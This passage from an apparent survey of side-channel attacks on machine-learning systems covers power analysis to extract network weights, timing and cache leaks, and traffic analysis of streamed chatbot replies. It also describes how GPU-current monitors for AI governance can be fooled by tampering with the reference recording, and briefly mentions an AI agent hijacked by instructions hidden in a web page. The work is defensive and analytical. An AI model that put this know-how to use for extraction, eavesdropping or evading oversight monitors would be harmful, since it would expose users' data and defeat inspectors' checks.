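An attacker knows the inputs to the first layer because they choose them, but must calculate the inputs to each deeper layer using the weights already recovered. To test whether CPA could recover a whole trained network this way, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the traces. Each trace gave the exact number of bits that flipped in the running total, without noise. The table shows how many of these ideal traces they needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

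| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, a larger classifier | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, a deeper classifier | 21 | About 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

An AES key, by comparison, takes fewer than ten.

Depth affects how hard a network is to copy much more than size does, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000, and failed at the second-to-last layer.

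One cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps about three significant decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 8 and 16 the gap is 0.0078. If the running total is 8 and the next input is 1, weights of 0.100 and 0.101 both bring the total to 8.1015625, as do 125 other weights that the format can represent. Even a perfectly precise measurement of that total cannot distinguish them. Other inputs will distinguish some of these candidates, but the total tends to grow as the layer adds more products, which makes the rounding coarser. Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight with its nearest neighbour. The two gave the same result for about a quarter of inputs when the weight was first in a sum, about half when it was second, and close to 100% when it came late in a long sum.

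The other cause is that a classifier is meant to discard information. Thousands of different photographs of cats should all get the label "cat", so the deeper the layer, the less its values vary from one picture to the next. CPA works by comparing runs in which the values differ. If an input to a layer is zero for every picture, the weight that multiplies it never affects the total, so there is nothing to measure. Cipher designers want values to vary, and after a few rounds of AES any two messages look unrelated.

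The attacker can partly make up for this by choosing inputs well. Real photographs worked better than random pixels in nearly every layer, presumably because they produce more varied values deep in the network. A convolutional layer also applies each weight to many patches of the picture, so Qaiss and colleagues picked the patch with the most varied values for each weight. On VGG-11, the attack worked with patches chosen this way but failed with one fixed patch, even with 40,000 traces.

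Their result also weakens the evidence from the earlier experiments on networks with random weights. When they drew weights evenly from the range −5 to 5, as in *BarraCUDA*, by the fourth layer the values exceeded the largest number the format can hold. With a standard random starting point, the values instead shrank towards zero. Neither network behaves like a trained one, so success on its first two layers is weak evidence of how far an attack on a real product would get.

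### Why an approximate copy is cheaper

Extracting a working copy of a network takes far fewer traces than extracting an exact one, because the rounding that hides a weight's last digits from the attacker also keeps them from affecting the output. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the running totals with and without the change usually became identical again within a few additions. The activation function removes more errors, because a slightly wrong negative number still becomes zero.

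If a layer's inputs are never negative, reversing the sign of every weight in a neuron changes the number of 1 bits by a nearly constant amount. This has little effect on a correlation, so the attack can recover the neuron's weights with their signs reversed. In the eight-layer network, this occasionally made the copy misclassify every picture in one class. The attacker can find such an error by testing a few labelled pictures from each class, and fix it by flipping the signs back.

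The copy made from 5,000 traces was about as useful as the real weights for designing inputs that fool the original network. A thief with only an incomplete copy can keep the early layers, train new later ones, and reach nearly the original accuracy with much less training data than training from scratch would take.

### What noise does to these figures

Real traces are noisy, and noise made the simulated attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues measured noise in units of one bit flip. With a standard deviation of 4, the attack needed about 200,000 traces to produce a working copy of the eight-layer network. With 8 it needed about 400,000, and with 16 even 800,000 were not enough.

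The Jetson experiments were much noisier. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise's standard deviation at about 850 by adjusting their simulation until it matched the success rate in *BarraCUDA*. They then attacked a trained network of the same design with 12.24 million traces and recovered 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly, and 1.7% of the second layer's.

The rule of thumb from the last section, 28/r² traces, gives a similar estimate. The Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2, so noise of 850 means a correlation of about 0.0024, which requires roughly five million traces. That estimate is probably too low because neighbouring weights look so alike.

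Other attacks could beat these numbers. The simulation used one moment in each trace for each weight, while *Kraken* shows that combining several can greatly reduce the number of traces needed. The simulation also covered only CPA, and an attacker who has studied an identical chip may do better. Finally, it covered only 16-bit floating-point networks. Integer arithmetic doesn't round its sums in this way, so Qaiss and colleagues think integer models may be easier to copy. Still, they knew of no attack that had recovered all the layers of a trained network of realistic depth from a device such as a Jetson, and they expect this to take new methods, not just better probes.

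### Inputs

An attacker who wants someone else's private input usually cannot make the victim process it again, so they may have only one trace to work with. Batina and colleagues recovered the input from a single trace of a small network whose structure they had already worked out. In a fully connected layer, every neuron multiplies the same input value by its own weight. With 100 neurons, a single trace therefore contains 100 multiplications of one unknown input value by 100 different known weights, and the attacker can run CPA over those multiplications instead of over separate runs.

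*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) also describes four attacks that recover images from the power draw of FPGA accelerators. One works without knowing the model's weights. Another works remotely on FPGAs that a cloud company rents out. A third trains a generative network to turn power traces into images, and the last arranges the measurements as a three-dimensional surface and rebuilds the image from it. A camera that processes medical or household images on such a chip can therefore leak them even if its memory and network connection are encrypted.

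### Membership of the training set

Whether a person's record was in a model's training data can be sensitive information, for instance if everyone in the data had the same illness. The usual test for this relies on the model being more confident about examples it was trained on. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) examines whether an attacker could detect that confidence from power measurements, without seeing the model's answer.

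The study used two microcontrollers and assumed that the attacker could hold the device, feed it the record being tested and measure the power it drew. The attacker also knew the model's structure and the record's correct label, and had similar data with which to train four stand-in models. These ran on an identical microcontroller and yielded 16,000 power traces, each the average of five measurements. Some traces came from examples in the stand-ins' training sets and others from examples outside them. A classifier then learned to tell the two groups apart, mainly from the end of the computation, when the model selects its answer.

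In the best case, the attack rated a randomly chosen member of the training set as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen outsider 90.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and an attacker who could see all the model's output probabilities got 94.5%. But this model had nearly memorized its 2,000 training images. It classified 94% of them correctly and only 19% of new images, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. On a handwritten-digit model that worked well on new images, the figure fell to 62%.

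To show that a record was in the training set, an attack must produce few false alarms. When Sanjaya and Mishra limited false alarms to 1% of non-members, the best attack on the same microcontroller identified 20% of the real members, and the attack on handwritten digits identified 1.4%. If one in a hundred candidate records were in the training set, only about one in six of the records that the best attack identified as members would be members. The attack is a concern for small, overfitted models trained on sensitive data, and much less so for models that generalise well.

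### How parallel arithmetic and batching change the signal

Larger accelerators do more at once, which usually makes the attacker's work harder. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured this on an FPGA run at a slow 1 MHz to get clear traces. With one multiplier, about 20,000 traces of the whole chip's power were enough to recover two 8-bit weights together. With eight or more multipliers in parallel, 100,000 traces gave no correct weights. In a simulation without noise, the limit was about 15 multipliers.

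Collecting more traces would not solve this. In a cipher, the circuits beside the target usually handle unrelated data, so their effect averages out. In this accelerator, every multiplier works on the same input with its own weight, so the power draw of the other multipliers also depends on the known input, and a wrong guess for the weight can match the total better than the right one. The attacker has to use a small electromagnetic probe that picks up only a few multipliers, in practice four or fewer on this FPGA.

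The attack in *Kraken* benefited from parallelism because the GPU applied the same weight to many inputs at once. When parallel units share a weight, an attacker who knows the inputs can add the units' signals together, but when they share only an input, their signals interfere with each other. Accelerators use both arrangements, in proportions that depend on the chip and its software.

Batching, in which a machine processes several inputs together, also has a mixed effect. When Horvath and colleagues increased the batch from one input to 16, the number of GPU threads rose 14-fold, but the number of traces they needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The small GPU could not run all those threads at once, so the computation mostly took longer. A data-centre GPU could run more of them at once. Other users' prompts in the same batch add noise for an attacker who wants one user's prompt.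 An attacker who wants the weights and can supply the whole batch gets more uses of each weight in every trace.

### How far the attacks reach language models

*Kraken* reports the experiment that comes closest to a large language model. It used an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Without opening the card, the researchers placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the chip, and then a metre away behind glass. They tuned their receiver to the GPU's clock signal, whose strength varies slightly with the data.

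The researchers ran the model many times with one weight fixed and many times with that weight set at random, then checked whether the two groups of traces differed. The groups differed with 300,000 traces, for batches of both 32 and 128 prompts. A similar test on the inputs found clear differences with 50,000 traces, although in that test the researchers changed every input and repeated the same one 32 times in each batch. These tests show that the radiation depends on the weights and inputs, but not that an attacker could recover them.

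Recovering a weight from the leak would take a lot of computing. On this card, each result that reaches a register combines eight weights. Even if the attacker can hold the contribution of seven of them constant, there are up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations to try for each weight. That much computing might be acceptable to someone who wants only the small set of weights that a company added to a public model. But holding the other seven constant is also difficult, because each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers that a user cannot edit. *Kraken* mentions forcing the values with a laser but says this may not be very practical.

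A data-centre GPU has many more processing blocks than a Jetson, so Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would need several probes and more money. The depth of large models is probably a bigger obstacle. GPT-3 has 96 blocks of layers, and even the noise-free simulation could not recover all 21 layers of ResNet-18. A large company's complete set of weights looks safe from this kind of attack for now, at least compared with the risk of someone stealing a decryption key from the memory bus.

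The risk to prompts is harder to judge. If the server runs a public model, the attacker knows the weights and the list of numbers that represents each token. They would only have to decide which of perhaps 100,000 known lists best fits the trace, rather than recover each number separately. None of the experiments described here does this on a language model.

### What masking and shuffling cost

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) applied masking to every part of a digit classifier on an FPGA. The network was unusually simple, with every weight either +1 or −1, but masking still multiplied the product of circuit area and computing time by 5.4. A faster design for adding masked numbers reduced this factor to 4.7. The protected circuit showed no leak at any single moment over millions of traces.

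A version with roughly half the area-time product began to leak after 270,000 traces. That may be acceptable for a device that processes a few queries a day, but a camera that processes 30 pictures a second would produce that many traces in two and a half hours.

Dubey and colleagues added a simple form of shuffling to hinder attacks that combine measurements of a value's two shares. Each layer's computation starts at a random neuron and continues in order. With shuffling, such an attack still failed after 3 million traces.

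Ganesan and colleagues used shuffling alone, on a small ARM processor. They showed that shuffling in software is unsafe, because the processor handles the random order as data and an attacker can recover it from the same traces. They therefore designed a hardware unit, BLACKJACK, to do the shuffling. It added 2.46% to the chip's area, 3.28% to its power and 0.56% to the running time.

Those overheads are tiny compared with masking's, but the claimed benefit is too large. Ganesan and colleagues argue that an attacker needs a trace for every possible order of the weights, which for 64 weights is a 90-digit number. CPA doesn't require the attacker to know the order. By the reasoning in the last section, an attacker who adds up the measurements from all 64 moments needs only about 64 times as many traces. BLACKJACK also shuffles the neurons, which raises this factor and makes it harder to tell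 which neuron a weight belongs to. The protection is worth its small overhead, but the estimate that an attack would take centuries assumes that the attacker doesn't combine measurements this way.

Horvath and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a lower-overhead way to hinder the attack on 16-bit models. If the running total starts from the layer's secret bias instead of from zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, with up to 4.3 billion combinations instead of 65,536.

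All these overhead figures come from microcontrollers and FPGAs. If masking added as much overhead on a data-centre GPU, a service would need almost five times the hardware for the same work, and the overhead could well be higher for multiplying full-sized weights than for the ±1 arithmetic that Dubey and colleagues protected. Operators of large models are more likely to rely on the noise of a big chip and on keeping people with probes away from it.

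### Using the signal to check what a GPU is doing

The same measurements could help enforce agreements on AI. Suppose a country or company promises to use certain GPUs only to run existing models, not to train new ones. An inspector could help verify this by measuring the current in the GPUs' power cables, which is harder to fake than reports from the GPUs' own software, because the operator controls that software.

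In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by an H200 data-centre GPU with a coil around its supply cable. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was especially easy to recognise because it updates the weights at regular intervals.

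A classifier like this learns from examples of forbidden work, and an operator may disguise the work in a way the examples don't cover. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that detection in the earlier study fell to between 48 and 88% when the operator trained only a small add-on to a model and mixed that training with other work. A separate test for weight updates raised detection back to at least 98%.

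Kimpson tried a different approach, also on an H200, and trained a detector only on permitted work, here inference and idling. The detector divides the recording into five-second windows, flags any that don't resemble permitted work, and raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows. Kimpson hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both side by side. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

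The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, because somebody has to make it on the operator's machine. If the inspectors forget to record idling, they will notice, because the alarm will sound almost constantly when the GPU idles. Sabotage is harder to notice. The detector sets its threshold so that 5% of a set of reference windows would exceed it. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows in that set. This raised the threshold so far that the detector missed every window of one run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The detector raised no extra false alarms and still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple check with known training would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to control what the GPU runs while they record the reference.

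The evidence so far comes from one GPU running one small model with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adjust the disguises to beat the detector. A commercial service runs many models under changing load, so its permitted work would look much more varied.

An operator might also worry that the inspector could use the coil to steal the model. Kimpson took about 200,000 samples a second, which is far too few to follow individual multiplications. Even on a much slower GPU, Horvath and colleagues needed at least 5 billion samples a second to see the effect of weights. The coil might still reveal the model's structure, since Maia and Xiao used a $3 sensor to recover a model's structure from a power cable.

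## Timing, on a shared machine and across the network

Power and electromagnetic attacks mostly need a probe or an antenna near the chip. A timing attack needs only a clock and a way to tell when a computation starts and ends, so an attacker can carry it out from another program on a shared machine or over the network.

Suppose a chip saves time by skipping multiplications by zero. A layer has 1,000 multiplications of one nanosecond each, so an input with 500 zeros takes 500 nanoseconds and an input with 600 zeros takes 400. Other activity on the machine shifts each measurement by around 1,000 nanoseconds, which hides the difference in any single run. If an attacker averages 10,000 runs of each input, each average is uncertain by about 10 nanoseconds, so the 100-nanosecond difference is easy to see. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used this kind of skipping to predict which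 class a network had assigned to its input.

Many timing leaks in AI systems arise because an optimization lets the system do less work for some inputs than for others, and the time saved depends on something secret.

### Recovering a key from total running times

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) introduced the method. The program under attack raises known messages to a secret exponent, with an extra multiplication for each 1 bit in the exponent. The attacker sees only the total time, but each multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and the attacker can work out which numbers the program would multiply for any guess at the exponent.

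The attacker times the victim on many messages and recovers the exponent bit by bit. To test whether the next bit is 1, they calculate how long the extra multiplication would take for each message and subtract that from the measured total. The totals then vary less if the bit is 1, because the subtraction removes a real source of variation, but vary more if it is 0, because the program never did the multiplication and the subtraction adds unrelated variation. With 100 steps left, each contributing one unit of variance, the subtraction lowers the variance to 99 if the bit is 1 and raises it to 101 if it is 0.

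On a 120 MHz Pentium, a multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and the whole operation took about 0.42 seconds. With 250 timings, the right guess beat a wrong one about 88% of the time. After a wrong guess, no later guess makes the totals more alike, so the attacker can easily notice the mistake and go back to correct it. The number of timings needed grows only in proportion to the length of the key.

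An ordinary neural network layer runs the same operations whatever its input, so attackers have had more success timing the caches, shortcuts and delivery methods around the arithmetic.

### What a co-tenant learns from the cache

A processor can read data from its cache in a few nanoseconds, while reading from main memory takes around a hundred. Programs on the same chip usually share part of the cache, so one program's activity changes how quickly another can read its own data.

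In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and reads the data again. If a read is slow, the victim has used memory that maps to the same part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out. Flush+Reload is more precise, but it requires memory that the attacker and victim share, such as a single copy of a common software library. The attacker removes one piece of the library from the cache, waits, and reads it. A fast read means the victim has used that piece since it was removed.

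Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used both methods to work out the structure of image classifiers running on a CPU. Neural network software does most of its computation through a matrix multiplication library, which splits large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The block size is public or easy to find, so an attacker who counts the blocks learns the sizes of the matrices, and from them the sizes of the layers. For example, if a convolutional layer has 64 input channels and its rearranged input matrix has 576 rows, each channel accounts for nine rows, so the filter is 3 × 3.

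For the classifier VGG, the attack cut the number of possible structures from more than 10³⁵ to 16, but it did not reveal the weights. It also relied on models running on CPUs that several cloud customers shared, which was common at the time.

GPUs leak information in similar ways when customers share them. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Leaky DNN, which recovered details of a network's structure from delays when a GPU switched between two users' programs. In another attack, Spy in the GPU-box, a program on one GPU competed for the cache of another GPU in the same machine and inferred details of the model running there. Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents the first attack but not necessarily the second.

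On a personal computer, the attacker may be an ordinary program running beside a local language model. *I Know What You Said* recovered tokens by watching the cache for lookups in the model's token table, and used timing to put them in order. This works for the reply because the model produces its tokens one after another, but the model looks up the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the attacker gets those in a scrambled order. Cache noise also adds false tokens and hides real ones.

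These lookups disappear from the CPU's cache if the whole model fits on the GPU. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) avoids this limit by observing a later step, in which software turns the model's output tokens back into text. That step is a standard part of generating a reply, so moving the model to the GPU doesn't hide the reply.

### GATEBLEED

Each core in recent Intel server processors has a unit for multiplying matrices, called AMX. To save electricity, the processor switches this unit off in stages when it is idle, a technique called power gating. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that a single AMX multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit has been used recently. After longer idle periods, the time rises in steps to about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles (roughly 10 microseconds). Intel had not documented these stages. The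 researchers observed them at every clock frequency and power limit they tried, and also inside an SGX enclave.

The attacker runs a program on the same core as the victim, and the operating system alternates between the two. Each time its turn comes, the attacker's program times one AMX multiplication. If the multiplication is fast, the victim used AMX recently. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's answer or know how long the model took.

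This reveals something only if the model uses AMX more for some inputs than for others. An early-exit model does, because it stops partway through once its confidence in the answer is high enough, which happens more often with examples from its training data. A mixture-of-experts model's AMX use can also vary between inputs if its experts differ in size. The table shows how often the attack was correct.

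| Model | What the attack inferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early-exit digit classifier | Whether the model stopped early | 99.7% |
| 24-layer transformer that can stop after layer 12 | Whether the input was in the training data | 81% |
| Two experts, at least 8 layers apart in depth | Which expert ran | 100% |
| Two experts, 4 layers apart | Which expert ran | 82% |
| Two experts, 2 layers apart | Which expert ran | 46% |

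In the last case the attack did no better than a coin toss. Many mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, and the experiments do not show that AMX would reveal which experts these models use. Kalyanapu and colleagues found more than a dozen places in popular AI software where similar leaks could occur, but they measured the expert leak on a small model of their own, trained on 784 sentences.

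The 81% figure also overstates the membership result. The attack identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. If one candidate in a hundred were a real member, only about one in 21 flagged records would be a training example.

The digit classifier test matters more for defence. The model's short and long paths took practically the same total time, so an observer could not have told them apart by measuring it. The AMX unit still revealed which path the model took, because it had been idle for longer on one path than on the other.

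Kalyanapu and colleagues also used AMX to make other leaks easier to detect. An attacker can time an AMX instruction to run just before the AMX unit drops to a lower power stage. A 200-cycle delay elsewhere, such as a cache miss, then grows to about 11,000 cycles. Combined with Spectre, a flaw that makes a processor briefly handle data it should not touch, this technique leaked one bit about every 15 seconds over an ordinary busy network. At that speed, a 256-bit key would take a little over an hour to leak. The attack requires the victim's machine to already be running a network-facing program with a suitable weakness.

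A large model that does its matrix multiplication on GPUs avoids the AMX leak. Kalyanapu and colleagues suspect that other accelerators with power gating could leak similarly, but they tested only AMX.

### Replies that arrive piece by piece

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length, because each encrypted message is longer than the original by a fixed amount. If that amount is 100 bytes, the tokens "I", " am" and " sorry" travel as messages of 101, 103 and 106 bytes. Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can subtract 100 to get the token lengths 1, 3 and 6.

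In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from such lengths. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model reconstructed around 27% of replies. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, sought less information from a wider range of services. They tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, even if the provider sent several tokens together. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Random extra spaces in the questions prevented the providers from answering from a cache.

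The researchers recorded the size of each encrypted message and the gap before the next one, then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise conversations about money laundering. They kept a fifth of the question versions for the test. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored more than 97%. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. On Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, at 83.5%, and lower still for Amazon's models.

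A government monitoring a whole network would find very few conversations on the topic it was looking for, so even rare false alarms could outnumber the real cases. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a population with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the attack could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The data cannot support that projection. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 ordinary questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while the classifier would have a one-in-five chance of catching the single real case. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. However, their attack improved steadily with more training data, and a real eavesdropper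 could watch the same person over many conversations.

Starting in June 2025, the researchers told the 28 providers about the attack. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or never replied. All the scores above predate the fixes.

### Reading more from the same traffic

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, went beyond topic detection and tried to reconstruct both the prompt and the reply. Their attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and saves many conversations along with the traffic each one produced. The attacker then finds the saved conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's and has a language model write a reply that fits the observed lengths. Finally, the attacker uses another model to guess the prompt and refine the guess over several rounds.

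On medical and legal applications, this attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, despite padding and batching. That figure measures similarity in wording and meaning, and Zhang and colleagues counted a text as recovered if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. An approximate reconstruction may still be enough to reveal a stranger's illness. The narrow subject helps the attacker, because a medical questionnaire allows far fewer plausible conversations than a general chatbot does. Zhang and colleagues found full defences in only one of the seven common ways of deploying a chatbot that they examined.

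*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) published traffic from 60,000 exchanges with ten openly available models. One classifier correctly identified the model about 96% of the time. It could distinguish two models built on the same base, because further training had changed how one of them writes. Another classifier used only the reply traffic to sort requests into six kinds, such as programming or summarising, and was right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

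They also recorded teams of AI agents performing ten kinds of task. An observer who saw all the agents' traffic to their model identified the task about 85% of the time, and one who saw only a single agent's traffic did so 66 to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Agents call the model repeatedly, in a pattern that depends on the task. With every size-based feature removed, the remaining pattern was still enough to identify the task more than half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

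These conditions favour an attacker, because the researchers ran all the models on their own server and the classifier always chose from a list that contained the right answer. But doubling the list to 20 models lowered its accuracy only to 92%, so a longer list alone is weak protection.

### Easy text arrives in bursts

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model or a lookup table drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft at once. After "the United", the draft "States of America" is probably right, so the server can send several tokens together. When the draft is wrong, the server sends only one. The sequence of large and small messages therefore shows which parts of the reply were easy to predict.

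Wei and colleagues tested whether this pattern could identify a question put to a medical chatbot. The attacker knew the 50 possible questions and had recorded the traffic for each one. With the randomness of the model's replies set low, the attack picked the right question 78–100% of the time across four kinds of speculative decoding. With it set high, the range was 24–99.6%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the attacker had to learn from similar questions instead of the real ones, accuracy in naming the disease or symptom fell to 20–40%.

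Hiding the length of each token doesn't stop this attack, because the number of tokens in a message still varies. When Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, the attack's accuracy stayed above 50%. They also showed that a customer of one system, which drafts text by looking it up in a private collection, could copy that collection at more than 25 tokens per second by observing which drafts succeeded.

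### A fast first token

Requests to a language model often start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or a long document. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache from an earlier request and reuses it for any later request that begins the same way, so the later request gets its first token sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can guess how another customer's request begins, send that text, and time the first token. A fast reply means somebody else sent the same text recently.

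An attacker may be able to reconstruct a private prompt by extending correct guesses. Even a hit on a published document shows that somebody has been using it and when. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found sharing between users on 7 of 17 commercial services. Providers have since limited sharing to requests within one account.

A cache hit is easier to detect when it saves more work. Sun and Xiao ran an 8-billion-parameter model on up to eight GPUs and sent test requests under varying load. With unprotected cache sharing, a single request could almost always detect a cached beginning of 16,384 tokens. A hit on 2,048 tokens saved only 20 to 40 milliseconds, too little to detect among queueing delays of several seconds. An attacker gets only one useful test of each guess, because the test itself puts the guessed text into the cache.

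A cache hit also frees the GPU sooner for the next request in the queue, so an attacker could in principle detect the hit by timing an unrelated request. This works in laboratory set-ups. Sun and Xiao tested the public services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by sending one request with a very long prompt and timing short requests around it. They found no measurable effect on the short requests, so services of that size may only need to hide the timing of the request that hits the cache.

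Even if each account has its own cache, users of the same account are still exposed to one another. This matters when a reseller serves many users through one account, when a thief has a customer's access key, or when an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page and probes its owner's other requests.

### Defences on the machine

Constant-time code does the same work whatever the secret is. Kocher warned that it is hard to write because compilers and caches reintroduce timing differences. It is also slow, because every case must take as long as the slowest. For RSA he proposed blinding, which multiplies the message by a secret random number before the operation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers the program multiplies. Blinding adds only two squarings and two multiplications to each operation.

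A neural network with shortcuts has no remedy that adds as little computation. A mixture-of-experts model would have to use every expert each time, just as it would to hide addresses, and that can take up to eight times the work. Even then, AMX can still leak if the unit was idle beforehand, and constant-time code does not hide the repeated ciphertexts that an interposer can see on the memory bus.

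Random delays are easier to add but give weak protection, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise, as it does for power traces. In Kocher's example, an attack takes 1,000 measurements when the running time varies by 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay that varies by one second raises this to about 10 million, but it also makes every user wait several seconds.

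Partitioning gives each customer their own cores, their own part of the cache, or a whole machine. It stops attacks by co-tenants, but no one else can use the capacity a customer leaves idle. It doesn't stop a hostile operator, who decides what runs where, and it has no effect on network traffic.

A server can share cores despite GATEBLEED if it controls the state of the AMX unit. Keeping the unit always on used up to 12% more power, and keeping it in its coldest state slowed work by 35%. Resetting it each time the operating system switched programs raised power use and slowed work by less than 2% each at fewer than ten switches a second. At 1,000 switches a second, it raised power use by nearly 12% and slowed work by 30%. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants of the attack.

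Separate prompt caches lose the savings from text that customers have in common. In Sun and Xiao's measurements, giving each account its own cache kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing. Their design, Isonomy, kept 98.4% while protecting every request from every other. Isonomy lets all requests use one cache, but if someone else's cached text speeds up a reply, it holds that reply until it would have been ready without that text. With this protection, a timing test was right at most about 54% of the time, compared with up to 99% without it. For the slowest tenth of requests, the first token arrived up to a quarter of a second later.

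Delaying only the first token can fail. *Mirage* (2026) points out that the model keeps generating tokens during the delay, and these accumulate and can reveal it. An attacker can also send several guesses at once and see which reply arrives first, since some servers first process the request that best matches the cache. *Mirage* therefore shifts the timing of the stream and releases the replies to such a group of requests together.

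### Defences on the network

A provider can protect a streamed reply by changing the sizes of the messages, grouping tokens into batches, or mixing in fake messages. The table shows how each defence affected an attack. The first three results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose replies stayed easy to read under these defences.

| Defence | Attack | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Topic detection, McDonald and Bar Or | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra bytes in each message |
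| Batches of five tokens | Topic detection, McDonald and Bar Or | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | Topic detection, McDonald and Bar Or | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Batches from several decoding steps | Speculative decoding, Wei and colleagues | Accuracy fell by up to 50% | Text arrives later |
| Random padding | Speculative decoding, Wei and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 70% | Up to 8.7 times the data |
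| Padding to a fixed size | Speculative decoding, Wei and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 98% | 230 times the data |

Random padding doesn't change the number of messages or the gaps between them, and its effect on the total size averages out over a long reply. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably reduced the risk from current attacks below a practical level. The results in *NetEcho* suggest that this judgement was optimistic, at least for specialised applications.

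Batching worked better on most of the other models tested, where sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But the attack still scored between 91 and 99% on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about four to six tokens at a time. Injecting extra packets disguises both packet sizes and the gaps between packets without slowing the reply, though it barely changed the attack's score for some models.

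Pouryousef and colleagues found a reason why partial defenses work poorly. When they removed either the size features or the timing features from their data, their classifier identified the model just as accurately, because the same information was still present in the bursts, the runs of consecutive messages in one direction.

Fixed-size padding adds less traffic than its factor of 230 suggests, because text is small. A 500-token reply of a little over 2,000 characters would grow to around half a megabyte, about the size of a photograph. To hide the timing as well, the provider would have to send these messages at a steady rate, which would delay replies that the model could have delivered faster. An eavesdropper could still see the reply's total length, which was enough to infer the language of a translation in earlier research that McDonald and Bar Or mention. To hide the length, the provider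 would also have to pad short replies with empty messages.

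## Trojan software and tampered system software

The attacks described so far exploit programs that leak by accident, but someone who writes or alters the software can make it leak on purpose. One way is to supply Trojan software, which does its stated job on secret data while also leaking that data. The customer gives the program the secrets it needs, so encryption and access control do not stop it from reading them. An attacker can instead tamper with the software beneath the customer's program, such as the firmware that starts the machine.

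A hostile program is harder to contain than a careless one because its author chooses which data to leak and how to encode it. Suppose noise in a timing signal makes an observer misread one bit in ten. A careless program may reveal little through that signal, but a hostile one can send each bit five times, so that an observer who takes the majority value misreads fewer than one bit in a hundred.

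### The confinement problem

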